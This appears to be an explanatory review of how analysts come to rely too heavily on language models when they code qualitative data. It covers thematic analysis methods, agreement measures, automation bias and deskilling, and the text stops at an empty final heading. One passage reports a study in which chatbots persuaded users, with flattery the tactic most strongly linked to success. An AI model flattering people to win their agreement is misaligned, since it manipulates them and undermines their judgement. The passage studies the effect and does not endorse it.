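# Overreliance on Language Models in Qualitative Analysis: How Machine-Generated Codes and Themes Displace Human Interpretation, and the Evidence

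## What do analysts do when they code data and build themes, and how do language models take part?

Qualitative analysis is the interpretation of non-numerical material, such as interview transcripts, field notes, open-ended survey answers and policy documents. Researchers in health, education, the social sciences and software engineering use it to learn how people understand their own circumstances. An analyst typically attaches short labels, called codes, to passages of text, then uses the codes to develop themes, which are patterns of meaning that run across the data. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can now produce both codes and themes.

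Overreliance on a language model means accepting its output without the scrutiny that the task requires. *From Assistance to Autonomy* (Kirsten, Borgert and colleagues, 2025) attributes it partly to researchers accepting a suggested interpretation because it sounds plausible, instead of questioning it. How much scrutiny is required depends on the analyst's goal, and qualitative researchers disagree about what that goal is.

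### One answer, several codes

In an interview about well-being at work, a software engineer was asked how the company promotes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and answered, "They don't. If they do, it's invisible to me." *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) prints two codes for this answer, "Perception on diversity, equity and inclusion" and "Not perceiving DEI initiatives". Human researchers wrote one and a language model wrote the other, and the experts who compared them did not know which was which. The second is probably the model's, because its instructions called for gerunds. The first code gives only the topic, so it would fit anyone who spoke about inclusion, warmly or bitterly, while the second records what this engineer said.

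Neither code captures the shift in the middle of the answer, where the engineer retreats from a flat denial to a claim about what is visible. An analyst might label that shift "giving the company the benefit of the doubt" or "inclusion as something that happens elsewhere", and the two readings lead to different conclusions. Analysts call coding of explicit content semantic and coding of what a speaker assumes or leaves unsaid latent.

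All of these labels are inductive, because the coder made them from the data. Deductive coding starts from codes fixed beforehand, say from a theory of workplace well-being, and the same answer might then go under "organisational support: absent". These codes are listed in a codebook, which defines each one and usually gives examples and rules for when it applies. Applying a codebook also takes judgement. *When LLMs fall short in Deductive Coding* (2025) describes codebooks as incomplete instruments, and the engineer's answer shows why, because it could describe missing support or missing information about support.

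"Theme" is the hardest of these terms to define. Braun and Clarke (2023), in *Approaches to thematic analysis*, illustrate this with a survey of people who have pernicious anaemia, a disease that hampers the absorption of vitamin B12. "Experiences with GPs" would be a topic summary, a heading that could have come from the survey question. "GP lottery" is a theme in the stricter sense, a pattern organised around one idea, which an analyst could identify only after reading the answers. It covers both patients with unhelpful doctors and patients who had good doctors but worried about losing their treatment if those doctors retired or moved on.

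### The six phases

The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke developed the version of thematic analysis that much of this literature cites. *Doing Reflexive Thematic Analysis* (Joy, Braun and Clarke, 2023) gives the current names of its six phases and illustrates them with Eileen Joy's doctoral research on child protection in Aotearoa New Zealand, which drew on five policy documents and interviews with 24 social workers.

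1. Familiarising yourself with the dataset. The analyst reads, rereads and makes casual notes on whatever arouses curiosity.
2. Coding. The analyst works through every item and labels each segment that may bear on the research question. Joy gave the semantic code "Māori as hard to reach" to text that framed Māori that way outright, and the latent code "brown-washing" to what she read as token use of Māori words and concepts.
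3. Generating initial themes. Codes go into provisional clusters, often several times over in different arrangements.
4. Developing and reviewing themes. The analyst takes each candidate back to the data and asks whether it fits and whether it matters. Often the answer is no, or only partly.
5. Refining, defining and naming themes. Each theme needs a central idea and clear edges. The analyst may still throw one out.
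6. Writing up. Extracts do not explain themselves, so the analyst has to argue what they mean.

The numbering of the phases is a little misleading, because analysts can return to earlier ones. Joy clustered her codes early, in the software package NVivo, because there were so many that she had begun to feel overwhelmed, and the program's hierarchy then fixed the clusters in place. After a break she went back to phase 2, changed her theoretical lens, recoded, and moved sheets of paper around on a wall until she had a different set of themes. Researchers call this process of forming, testing and revising an understanding sensemaking, and it happens largely when analysts return to earlier phases.

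Coding is also slow. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study of security operations staff, assigned 3,822 codes from 48 categories, a median of 147 per interview.

### What a disagreement between coders means

That team followed the six steps but also built a shared codebook, had two authors code each interview independently, and resolved their disagreements after every three or four interviews. This is closer to what Braun and Clarke call a codebook approach than to their own. They divide thematic analysis into three approaches, which differ in how analysts interpret two coders labeling the same passage differently.

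In a coding-reliability approach, analysts treat disagreement between coders as error and a researcher's personal slant as a bias to control. Coders apply a fixed codebook separately, a statistic measures how far they agree, and high agreement counts as evidence of accuracy. A language model fits in easily as one more coder. Overreliance here means accepting labels that a careful check against the codebook would have ruled out, and researchers can count those labels.

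Codebook approaches use a codebook to record an analysis as it develops, often because a team has split up a large dataset to meet a deadline. When coders disagree, they discuss it and may rewrite a definition. Kirsten and colleagues interviewed 15 human-computer interaction researchers who knew this stage well. One recalled agreement between coders of a "cruel 20–30%", another met colleagues nearly every day to raise the figure, and several said the arguments had helped them understand the data better. A team overrelies on a model at this stage if it adopts the model's definitions before anyone has debated them.

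Reflexive thematic analysis, Braun and Clarke's own approach, treats the researcher's perspective as a resource. One analyst often works alone, and coder agreement is not a goal. Two people who code the engineer's answer differently have read it from different standpoints, and one set of themes can be stronger than the other, but neither is the correct one. This makes overreliance much harder to detect. An analyst who accepts a model's code without thinking it through has skipped the interpretation that the method consists of, even if any reader would endorse the code. An experiment that measures only accuracy will not detect this.

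### How a model produces codes and themes

A language model needs some text and an instruction, called a prompt, which can be a single line. For interviews with survivors of firearm violence, *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) asked only for a list of the themes in an excerpt. The prompt avoided the word "codes" because it often produced output about slang. Martinez Montes and colleagues used a longer coding prompt of 1,485 tokens (words or pieces of words). It told the model to act as an expert researcher and supplied the research question, criteria for a good code and a fixed output format. The prompt went through eight versions, partly because early ones produced passages that were not in the interview.

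Before any coding, a program cuts the transcript into passages. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis*, Jeldtoft and Yousef (2026) made each passage two consecutive question-and-answer pairs, because shorter passages lose context and longer ones seemed to make the output of their small open model, Mistral 7B, less stable. The model then returns codes for each passage, with a justification. It coded one Danish interviewee's memory of brewery work at 10 kroner an hour as "work history", "economic change" and "positive life experience". In *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis*, Ornelas, Araújo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the use of GPT-4, which coded an engineer's remark about a manager, "She had false empathy, it wasn't genuine", as "recognition of false empathy" and "observation of inauthentic managerial behavior".

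Coding passage by passage produces many near-duplicate codes, so the next step is to merge them. *Automated Thematic Analysis for Clinical Qualitative Data* (Yi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline, run on GPT-4o mini, in which a program finds pairs of codes with similar meanings and the model classifies each pair as the same concept, a category and its subcategory, or unrelated. The pipeline merges equivalent codes. It also merges each rare code into its broader parent code, or drops it if it has no parent.

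Analysts then prompt the model for themes. The prompt in *LLM or Human?* (2026) includes instructions to avoid mechanical themes and to give each theme a name, a definition and a list of its codes. Each code is still linked to a passage, so the themes come with quotations. The false-empathy codes were placed in a theme named "Learning by Contrast with Negative Models", with identifiers for the supporting quotations and speakers. Martinez Montes and colleagues ran this stage first on each interview separately, then again to merge and rank the themes from all 15.

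Choices that look technical can shape the result. Jeldtoft and Yousef had Mistral 7B draw its first themes from 12 random codes and then sort later codes into existing themes where possible. It produced 10 themes, compared with a human analyst's 19, and its largest theme held 148 codes, compared with 54 in the human's largest. It also put the code "limited access to child healthcare" under "Struggles in Education". Jeldtoft and Yousef suspect that the early themes absorbed later codes. Mistral 7B is far weaker than the models researchers can use now, so the misplaced code is poor evidence about current systems, but a stronger model given the same sorting procedure might still favour the themes it made first.

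Some faults, such as invented quotations, have become easy to catch. In *TACT*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash side by side, and a program traced all 1,405 of the models' quotations back to the source text. Their procedure leaves researchers, who have first coded a sample of the data themselves, to judge whether a code is a good reading of its quotation. The automated pipeline of Yi and colleagues has no such step and runs from transcript to finished themes without requiring anyone to read the interviews.

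### Who codes first

In a model-first workflow, the analyst sees the model's codes before forming any. Ornelas and colleagues read their excerpts, had GPT-4 code them, and then merged, reworded or discarded the results. The analyst can do very little during coding. In a session that *Human-AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2026) reproduces, a chat assistant offers to begin phase 2, the researcher agrees in a few words, and the assistant returns an account of extracted phrases, each with its location and a brief interpretation.

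In a human-first workflow, people code before the model does. DeRegnaucourt, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research*, recommend that people build the codebook, then use the model to suggest alternatives and to apply the finished codebook to the remaining data. In *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), a study of urban planning, the researchers coded their material first, had Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 apply the resulting codebook, and reviewed the output. In Choudhuri and colleagues' procedure, the researchers code only a sample beforehand, 10% by default, while the models search all the data.

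In a parallel workflow, a person and a model code the same material separately, and the researcher then compares the results. Boudourides (2026), in *LLMs for qualitative and mixed-methods social network analysis*, wants researchers to inspect each difference, which may expose a vague code, a local idiom the model missed, or an assumption the human coder had not noticed. Real tools mix this workflow with others. CollabCoder, as *DeTAILS* (2025) describes it, lets analysts code independently, with optional model suggestions, and then reconcile their codes. Analysts who accept the same suggestion will have few differences to reconcile.

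The order matters because of two biases. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. An analyst shows this bias when they delete "giving the company the benefit of the doubt" only because the model generated "not perceiving DEI initiatives".

Anchoring is the tendency of a person's answer to shift toward the first answer they see. A senior colleague's code can anchor an analyst, as a model's can, and a model's code can do so even when the analyst thinks it is poor and tries to improve it. Analysts who code the data before seeing the model's codes protect their initial codes from this effect, but automation bias can still influence them when they compare the two sets.

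### Measuring agreement

Suppose two coders decide, for each of 100 passages, whether a code applies, and they agree on 80. If each applies the code to half the passages, they would agree on about 50 by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they filled:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The correction for chance matters most for rare codes. If two coders each apply a code to 10 of 100 passages, with no overlap, they still agree on the 80 that neither coded. But by chance they would be expected to agree on 82, so kappa is about −0.11.

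Boudourides suggests revising the prompt when agreement between person and model, measured by kappa, falls below 0.70, but calls the figure illustrative. Choudhuri and colleagues use the same default threshold for Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that can handle more than two coders.

Other studies treat the human's codes as the standard and score the model against them. Suppose a human applies a code to 50 passages and the model applies it to 40, of which 30 are among the human's 50. Precision is the share of the model's labels that match the human's, 30/40 or 0.75. Recall is the share of the human's labels that the model found, 30/50 or 0.60. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, here 0.67. If there were 100 passages in all, the same coding would have a kappa of only 0.4, so F1 and kappa scores are not interchangeable. The model's 10 extra labels count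 as mistakes even if the code fits those passages and the human missed them.

Choudhuri and colleagues compared their models' coding with two sets of human labels. The first set came from another team, which had labeled discussion threads about GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, by hand. Against those labels, the models' final coding reached an F1 of 0.71 to 0.72. Some of the shortfall arose because the new codes drew finer distinctions, and nine of the 72 had no counterpart in the older scheme to match. Against the researchers' own coding of 50 threads, kappa was 0.79 to 0.85, but the researchers were using a codebook that models had drafted and they had edited, so this agreement shows that people and models applied the same definitions similarly. Two of the researchers also coded 50 other threads before seeing any model output and found nothing that the models' candidate codes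 lacked, which is better evidence on whether people would have arrived at those definitions themselves.

Agreement among human coders is also weaker evidence of quality than it seems. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) reports that human coders can agree because they share an overly conservative reading of a code, and that a model's coding may be more appropriate in such cases. Agreement between analysts and a model is hard to interpret in studies of overreliance, because analysts who adopt the model's codes by default will agree with it very well. To distinguish deference from independent convergence, researchers need an unassisted baseline, the codes that comparable people give to the same data without seeing the model's suggestions.

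## What does an analyst lose by reviewing codes instead of making them?

Agreement statistics compare finished codes, but many writers on qualitative method value the codes less than the understanding an analyst builds while making them. If they are right, an analyst who reviews a model's codes can end up with excellent codes and a poor grasp of the interviews. *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (2026), in its review of research on automated coding, likewise treats labels as a means of helping researchers discover and confirm their theories.

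### Coding as a way of thinking

In *One size fits all?*, Braun and Clarke describe themes as outputs of analysis. They argue that researchers who fix their themes before coding can hardly get more than topic summaries, because nobody can fully foresee a pattern of meaning before building it from codes. They also borrow the term "analytic foreclosure" for stopping too soon, such as presenting single observations as themes when further work could have combined several into something richer.

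In grounded theory, researchers build a theory of a social process from their data. Charmaz (2012), in *The Power and Potential of Grounded Theory*, coded one interview extract twice. In the extract, a patient with lupus describes a hospital doctor who ordered her to take off her dark glasses and tore up the contact details of the doctor who had supplied them. Coding for topics gave "conflict with doctor" and "physician control". Coding line by line for actions gave "trying to gain a voice", "attempting to bargain" and "offering evidence, being discounted". The action codes show the doctor repeatedly refusing what the patient offers, a sequence an analyst can look for in other interviews.

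Charmaz attributes part of the gain to the effort of finding a verb for every line. But her two codings are a demonstration by one expert, and a model will also produce gerunds if prompted to. The argument therefore has to depend on how searching for words affects the analyst.

*The Constant Comparative Method of Qualitative Analysis* (Glaser, 1965) sets out two rules for coding. First, while coding an incident, the analyst compares it with earlier incidents in the same category. Second, after three or four incidents, when ideas about the category start to distract from the next passage, the analyst stops coding and writes a memo, a working note that develops those ideas as far as the data support them.

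Glaser's examples come from research on nurses and dying patients. Remarks such as "He was so young" went into a category called "social loss", the nurse's estimate of how great a loss the death would be to the patient's family or society. By comparing the remarks, the researchers found that nurses revised the estimate as they learned more about a patient, and that patients with higher estimates tended to get better care. Age seemed to be the baseline for the estimate until the researchers came across an 85-year-old woman whom the nurses considered a great loss because of her "wonderful personality". Glaser says analysts can often make these comparisons from memory because they had to study each incident to code it. A reviewer who has not studied the earlier incidents can recall much less to compare.

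Writing memos can help an analyst connect cases that share no code. Charmaz wrote a memo about a voice student whose surgeon had warned that she might never sing again. This led Charmaz to compare the student with a woman in cardiac rehabilitation who thought her condition was minor until a nurse told her that staff counted angina as a heart attack. Charmaz then began to ask how people act before they understand what their diagnosis means.

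Codes can also change which data a researcher collects. Charmaz recounts how the sociologist Jennifer Lois, studying mothers who homeschooled their children, used the code "time sacrifice" and could not explain what it described. Lois returned to her data with new questions, made new codes and went on interviewing. She developed a theory of emotions such as nostalgia and dread, which a person can feel only by connecting the present to the past or the future. A researcher who leaves all coding until after the last interview cannot use the codes to decide what to ask in interviews, whether a person or a model does the coding.

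### An invented example

The interviews in this example are invented. A researcher is studying people who look after a relative with dementia at home. In the third interview, a daughter says of the nurse who visits every week:

> I don't tell her about the nights. She's got enough on her plate.

The researcher codes this "not wanting to burden the nurse". It is a fair descriptive code, and it fits with remarks by other carers about overstretched staff. Then, in the ninth interview, a son says:

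> You mention the nights and there's a form, and then someone's asking if he'd be better off in a home. So the nights are fine.

Keeping quiet about the nights may serve a different purpose than the researcher first thought. A page further on in the third transcript, the researcher finds the daughter mentioning that the nurse "writes everything down", a line that had seemed too trivial to code. The researcher gives the passage a new code, "keeping the nights off the record", and writes a memo on whether carers see the nurse as a helper or an inspector. After rereading everything under the old code, the researcher sees two other passages differently. But a third carer does seem worried about the nurse's workload, so the old code stays there.

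From the tenth interview on, the researcher asks people what they leave out when the nurse visits. A husband replies that he leaves nothing out, because he wants his wife to get a place in a care home and needs the record to look bad. The researcher now has the beginnings of a theme about carers who decide what to disclose based on the outcome they want from the record.

When a new category appeared in a large study, Glaser advised analysts to code for it from that point on. He recommended recoding earlier data only if the category was central and new incidents kept adding to it, which would be true of this one.

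### What a reviewer would still do

Suppose that a model had coded all the interviews and the researcher's job was to approve the results.

| Step | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|
| Rereading | Reads the quoted passage, and the page around it only by choice. "Writes everything down" is easy to miss if the model left it uncoded. |
| Choosing words | Judges whether the model's words fit, and looks for others only if they do not. |
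| Comparing passages | Sees the passages that the model grouped. A comparison that the model did not make is hard to notice. |
| Writing memos | Writes them only if the procedure calls for it. |
| Revising earlier codes | Can correct the model, but has no earlier reading of their own to overturn. |

A strong current model given every transcript might code the third interview as "keeping the nights off the record" on its first attempt, and the reviewer would be right to approve the code. But because this reviewer would never have taken the daughter's explanation at face value, they would have less reason to check which of the other carers meant what they said, and would know less about the interviews as a result.

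Reviewers can do more than the minimum. In the workflow Ornelas and colleagues propose, people do all of the first reading so they can later recognise where a model's suggestions differ from what participants meant. *Acceptability of blinded continuous glucose monitoring for people with serious mental illness* went further, with researchers coding the interviews by hand and giving the model only the finished codes to sort into two existing theoretical frameworks.

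Coding is also not the only way to get to know data. Glaser described analysts who found explicit coding a burden and just inspected their material and wrote memos. *From Coding to Conversation* (2026) challenges the central place of coding and proposes analysis through conversation with generative AI. The more defensible argument is therefore that analysts need to do sustained interpretive work on the data, and that coding is the usual way to make sure they do, whereas someone can approve a list of codes without doing that work.

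### What twenty researchers would hand over

Schroeder, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty qualitative and mixed-method researchers between June and August 2024 for *Large Language Models in Qualitative Research*. Sixteen were doctoral students, and fourteen were already exploring language models for collecting or analysing data. Most talked about ChatGPT.

These researchers most easily saw a use for models in peripheral tasks, such as drafting recruitment messages, translating consent forms and finding a half-remembered passage. They disagreed about coding. Some wanted a model to take over the tedious first round, while others preferred to write the codes themselves and have a model apply them. One researcher had devised 16 or 18 categories by hand, then used a model to search millions of Reddit comments for rare kinds of gender-based harassment and analysed the results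 manually. Another gave ChatGPT text they already had intuitions about, to see whether its codes would match, and found the codes uninteresting. Four struggled to reconcile automated coding with their idea of qualitative work.

Above all, they wanted people to decide what the data meant. Several also valued details that transcripts leave out, such as a hesitation or a movement during the interview. One worried about being given ready-made themes: "how do I know that I haven't missed something that is potentially interesting?"

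The interviewees' complaints about vague, generic codes concern the ChatGPT of mid-2024 and are now outdated. Their worry about lost sensemaking is still more relevant because it does not depend on the model being bad. It may apply even more to better models, since a reviewer who finds fewer mistakes has fewer reasons to go back to the text. However, these are the expectations of a small group, recruited partly through the interviewers' own networks, and most of them had not used models extensively in their research.

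### Four possible losses

Critics tend to run together several things that an analyst or a team might lose, and the evidence differs from one to the next.

The most obvious loss is knowledge of the data. Seven of Schroeder and colleagues' interviewees said that conducting interviews and going through them by hand helped them make sense of the material, and one who had coded manually reported better connections between themes as a result. These are self-reports, and nobody appears to have published a direct test. In a simple one, some analysts would code a set of transcripts while others reviewed a model's codes for the same set, and both groups would then answer questions without the transcripts about who said what and which interviews contradict a given theme. *Qualitative Coding Analysis through Open-Source Large Language Models* (2026) had four researchers code a five-page transcript both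 manually and with a model's help, and asked them about the experience in a survey and interviews. Each researcher used the same transcript for both tasks and could carry over what they learned from one to the other, so the design could not have isolated this loss.

Awareness of one's own assumptions is harder to test. In the invented example, the researcher first took the daughter at her word. A researcher who had worked as a nurse might want to ask why that reading came so easily. Braun and Clarke describe a real study of foreign domestic helpers in Hong Kong. The researcher, Ho, examined his own memories of hiring such workers and of being a junior nurse while he considered what the interviewees had left unsaid. *Memoing for Conceptual Emergence* makes a related argument for memos, which give researchers room for this kind of reflection. A reviewer who begins from the model's reading may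 never form a first reading to examine. The comparison that Boudourides recommends could reveal such assumptions, but only if the analyst has already written their own codes. These claims are argued rather than measured, although an open letter against generative AI treats the case as strong enough to reject such tools for reflexive work.

Teams may also lose discussion. Glaser advised analysts to take their ideas to teammates, who could add points from their own coding and say what the analyst had overlooked. Schroeder and colleagues worked in a similar way. Three of them each coded two interviews and drafted a codebook, and then they merged the drafts. If they had started from one model's codebook, they would have had a single draft to edit and probably less to argue about. But one of their interviewees, who had coordinated a project with many coders, thought it would have been more accurate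 to discuss the codes more carefully at the start and then use a tool to apply them. That team would lose only the later arguments about difficult passages. Developers have built tools such as CollabCoder to support such arguments, but so far there is only recollection and opinion on how much they improve the findings.

The loss of training for junior researchers is the only one with experimental evidence, all of it from other kinds of work. *AI as Teammate* (2026), in a discussion of medical training, defines deskilling as the decay of a skill that someone has stopped using. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses its title word for novices who never acquire the skill. Never-skilling is the likelier danger for a doctoral student whose first project consists of reviewing a model's codes.

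The article's main evidence is a randomised trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, gave half of them an AI assistant, and tested everyone minutes later on the concepts they had just used. The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the group without it 67%. *Brainrot* (2026) adds that the deficit was largest among engineers who used the assistant passively, and that the assistant did not make engineers significantly more efficient.

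*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found something similar with logic puzzles. Participants who had requested help from a simulated assistant did worse once it was gone, and their performance depended more on how much they had kept reasoning independently than on how often they had asked for help. Participants chose when to ask, so some of this may reflect differences between those who asked and those who didn't. The result still fits the argument about coding well, because it ties the harm to the thinking that people skip. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show what happens over a whole apprenticeship, and both used tasks with right answers, which interpretive coding often lacks.

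Evidence that experts lose skills is weaker. After hospitals introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy, experienced doctors working without it found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections to interpreting this as lost skill: the study was observational, it covered only nineteen doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* warns that scientists' ability to evaluate evidence may also decline, but this is a prediction. If it did happen to experienced qualitative researchers, they might be slow to notice, because they have no equivalent of a doctor's detection rate for interpreting interviews.

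### Researchers have long delegated coding

Senior researchers have published for decades on data that their assistants coded. Karjus (2026) notes in *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* that researchers can now give directly to a model the instructions they once gave to research assistants or crowd-workers. If it was acceptable for assistants to do the coding, it is not obvious why an analyst should lose anything when a model does it.

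The objection holds for the research that Karjus mainly discusses, in which researchers use a coding scheme to turn texts into variables and then analyze those variables statistically to answer the research question. They need labels that are accurate enough for the purpose, but they do not need to know every text intimately.

The argument is less convincing for interpretive work. Assistants who coded interviews also read them, so somebody on the team was thinking about the data. In the invented example, an assistant who had coded the third and ninth interviews could tell the professor that the old code no longer made sense and explain why. A model can flag the same problem, and a good one will explain it, but nobody on the team knows the interviews as the assistant did. The assistant was also learning to do research by coding.

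Delegation had critics before language models. Braun and Clarke note that some proponents of codebook methods see their own team-based approach as a compromise of qualitative principles. The objection does establish that many senior researchers have known their data partly at second hand. Nobody seems to have measured how much their findings suffered, if they did, and it would be unfair to hold models to a higher standard than human delegation.

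### The same fear about earlier software

Worries about distance from the data predate language models. Gibbs (2002) describes how secretaries and audio typists took over documenting research sessions from researchers, who had taken notes by hand, and how this affected researchers' closeness to their material. When programs for storing and retrieving coded passages spread, critics feared that they would distance researchers too much from the data and make analysis shallower.

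Paulus and Jackson, in *The Future of Qualitative Data Analysis Software*, trace criticism of qualitative analysis software back to 1996, when Coffey, Holbrook and Atkinson warned that it would push researchers towards a single method. Fielding and Lee rebutted this the same year. Paulus and Jackson object that scholars still cite the original warning even though the software has changed considerably. Some researchers who moved from paper to screen also reported becoming so absorbed in coding that they had to find ways to step back.

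This history is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about language models, including the untested ones about lost knowledge and self-awareness. It does less to show that models will prove harmless, because the older programs mostly kept track of codes that a person had written, while a language model supplies the interpretation. Even keeping track of codes could interfere with analysis, as it did when NVivo's hierarchy held Joy's early clusters in place, but she had made the clusters herself and knew the data well enough to take them apart.

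The two kinds of software have also merged. One of Schroeder and colleagues' interviewees received thematic summaries from the analysis program Atlas.ti and did not much like them, and another said that the AI features in such programs were there "not by choice". Researchers who open a familiar program to code their interviews may now be shown suggested codes, and end up reviewing those without having decided to.

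## Why do analysts accept machine suggestions by default?

Analysts can reject any code that a model suggests, but people often follow automated suggestions even when they could reject them. Psychologists began studying this in the 1990s, as automated aids became common in aircraft cockpits. Most of the evidence on why people defer still comes from tasks with right answers, with little from qualitative coding.

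### From cockpits to chatbots

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. They divided automation bias into two kinds of error. An error of commission is following an automated instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it, as when an analyst approves a code that the passage contradicts. An error of omission is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when an analyst overlooks a pattern because the model did not code it.

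In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested 80 students who tracked a target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right. The aid missed six of the 100 events, and students who had it overlooked an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average.

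These students expected the aid to make mistakes. They thought it gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They also responded correctly to more events overall than the students without the aid (88.7 compared with 83.7).

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found a similar pattern with a chatbot. They gave 359 people seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer, and let about two thirds of them consult GPT-4o. Hidden prompts made GPT-4o give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong one to others. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. People with access solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

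Some participants would have made the same mistake alone, so the fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm than the 79.8% figure. Because Shaw and Nave planted the errors, the result reflects the users' behaviour more than GPT-4o's, and a drop in errors from newer models does not by itself make the result outdated. They call this behaviour cognitive surrender and distinguish it from using a calculator for one step of a problem while still reasoning about the rest.

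### The first plausible answer

Anchoring could be especially strong in inductive coding because analysts start without a settled view. Cheng and Houben (2026), in *Who's Sense is This?*, argue that an AI system is likely to supply an insight while the user's understanding is still vague. They cite research on groups analysing crimes, in which people who saw others' insights too early risked focusing on them without examining their quality. They present no new data and note that researchers have hardly studied overreliance in sensemaking.

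*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) reports the experiment closest to interpretive coding. Welzel and Vincent had 47 people read O. Henry's short story "After Twenty Years" and complete an analytical and a creative writing task, with an AI suggestion for one of the two tasks. The suggestion was a complete answer for the analytical task and a list of points for the creative one. They also compared the unassisted responses with the suggestion that other participants had seen, because two people writing about the same story will share some words anyway.

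In the analytical task, people who saw the suggestion wrote responses more like it. Word overlap (the share of distinct words across two texts that appear in both) rose from 0.104 to 0.128. A score for matching sentiment rose from 0.070 to 0.147, while similarity in overall meaning did not change significantly. In the creative task, only the sentiment score rose significantly.

These are small differences from an exploratory study with several outcome measures. They also show influence rather than anchoring specifically, because participants were free to use the suggestion on purpose. Thirty-seven of the 47 said they had, more often for direction than for wording. The suggestions contained no errors, so using them was not necessarily overreliance, which is why Welzel and Vincent call what they measured "adoption".

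*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) provides one report of this pull from an ordinary coding project. A researcher who had seen a model's labels before applying a codebook to the full dataset said the labels had made them more sensitive to one category, "Obedient". The researcher had already coded a sample without the model, which may have limited the effect. Agreement was slightly higher between human and model (kappa 0.55) than between the two human coders (0.49), but the gap is too small to attribute to anchoring. Better evidence requires experiments that vary whether analysts see the model's codes before doing their own coding.

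### Fluent answers

Models write codes in confident, grammatical language and can attach a justification to each. Analysts may take this polish as a sign of careful interpretation, even though a model can justify a poor code as smoothly as a good one.

Researchers have come close to isolating this effect outside qualitative coding. Welzel and Vincent describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people were less likely to rely on wrong answers that expressed uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but...". The size of the reduction depended on the phrasing.

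In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with a chatbot were substantially more persuasive than a hint that stated only which answer was correct. People also followed chatbots 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. The researchers found an advantage in arguing for the truth only among people who were already confident in their own answer.

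A conversation differs from a hint in more than fluency, though. A chatbot can also give reasons, answer objections and flatter the user, and flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success. Researchers could test the effect of fluency on qualitative coding by showing analysts the same code in polished and rough wording. Nobody appears to have done this, so the effect on coding remains an inference.

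### The cost of checking

To verify a code, an analyst has to reread the passage and often the page around it. A typical interview in the study of security operations staff had 147 codes, so at one minute per code, a reviewer would need almost two and a half hours to check it.

A reviewer can tell quickly whether a suggested code contradicts its quotation, but deciding whether another reading would be better takes nearly as much work as coding the passage from scratch. An analyst who bought a tool to save that work has a good reason to stop at the quick check.

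Giorgino (2026), in *AI and the PI*, describes an asymmetry between generation and verification: AI has made plausible code and prose easy to produce without similarly reducing the expertise needed to evaluate them. This is an opinion based on experience in computational biophysics. Welzel and Vincent summarise supporting experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people relied on AI less when checking its recommendation took less mental effort than solving the task themselves. In qualitative coding, the evidence consists of comments. For example, some of Ornelas and colleagues' participants suspected that verifying a model's codes might take more effort than verifying a person's.

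Time pressure did not increase deference to a chatbot in Shaw and Nave's second experiment, in which some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per problem. Those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time under pressure and 74.6% of the time without it. This counts against the simple explanation that people defer mainly to save time, although consulting a chatbot also takes time, which may have hidden an effect. Welzel and Vincent's participants adopted features of the suggestions but did not finish any faster.

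When checking takes so much effort that analysts seldom do it, they also cannot learn how good the model is. This second effect may matter more over a long project. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people discussed a series of questions with a chatbot that was either consistently right or consistently wrong. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they ended up following the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the reliable one 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, and Jones and colleagues concluded that the two were equally persuasive. Qualitative analysts have no answer key, so rereading the data is almost their only source of feedback.

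### A missed theme leaves nothing to reject

A reviewer can correctly approve 40 codes and still not notice that the model missed an important pattern. The reviewer can spot a bad code by reading the list, but has to think of a missing one unprompted, which means doing some of the coding.

Skitka's first experiment shows that an aid can cause this kind of error. Students without the aid noticed nearly all of the six events that it failed to announce to the other group, so the events were not hard to see, but students with the aid had largely stopped looking. In a second experiment with 144 students, training about both kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omissions. Adding a second crew member reduced neither kind of error, which is discouraging for teams that rely on a second reviewer to find what the first one missed.

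Applying this to coding is again an inference. Omissions could be more serious there because they may be harder to notice, since a neglected pattern in an interview is less visible than a gauge moving into a red zone. They could also be less serious, because a model can find passages that a tired analyst would have missed, much as the aid helped students respond to more events overall. Researchers can count omissions only by comparing assisted coding with an unassisted baseline.

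### From interpreting to approving

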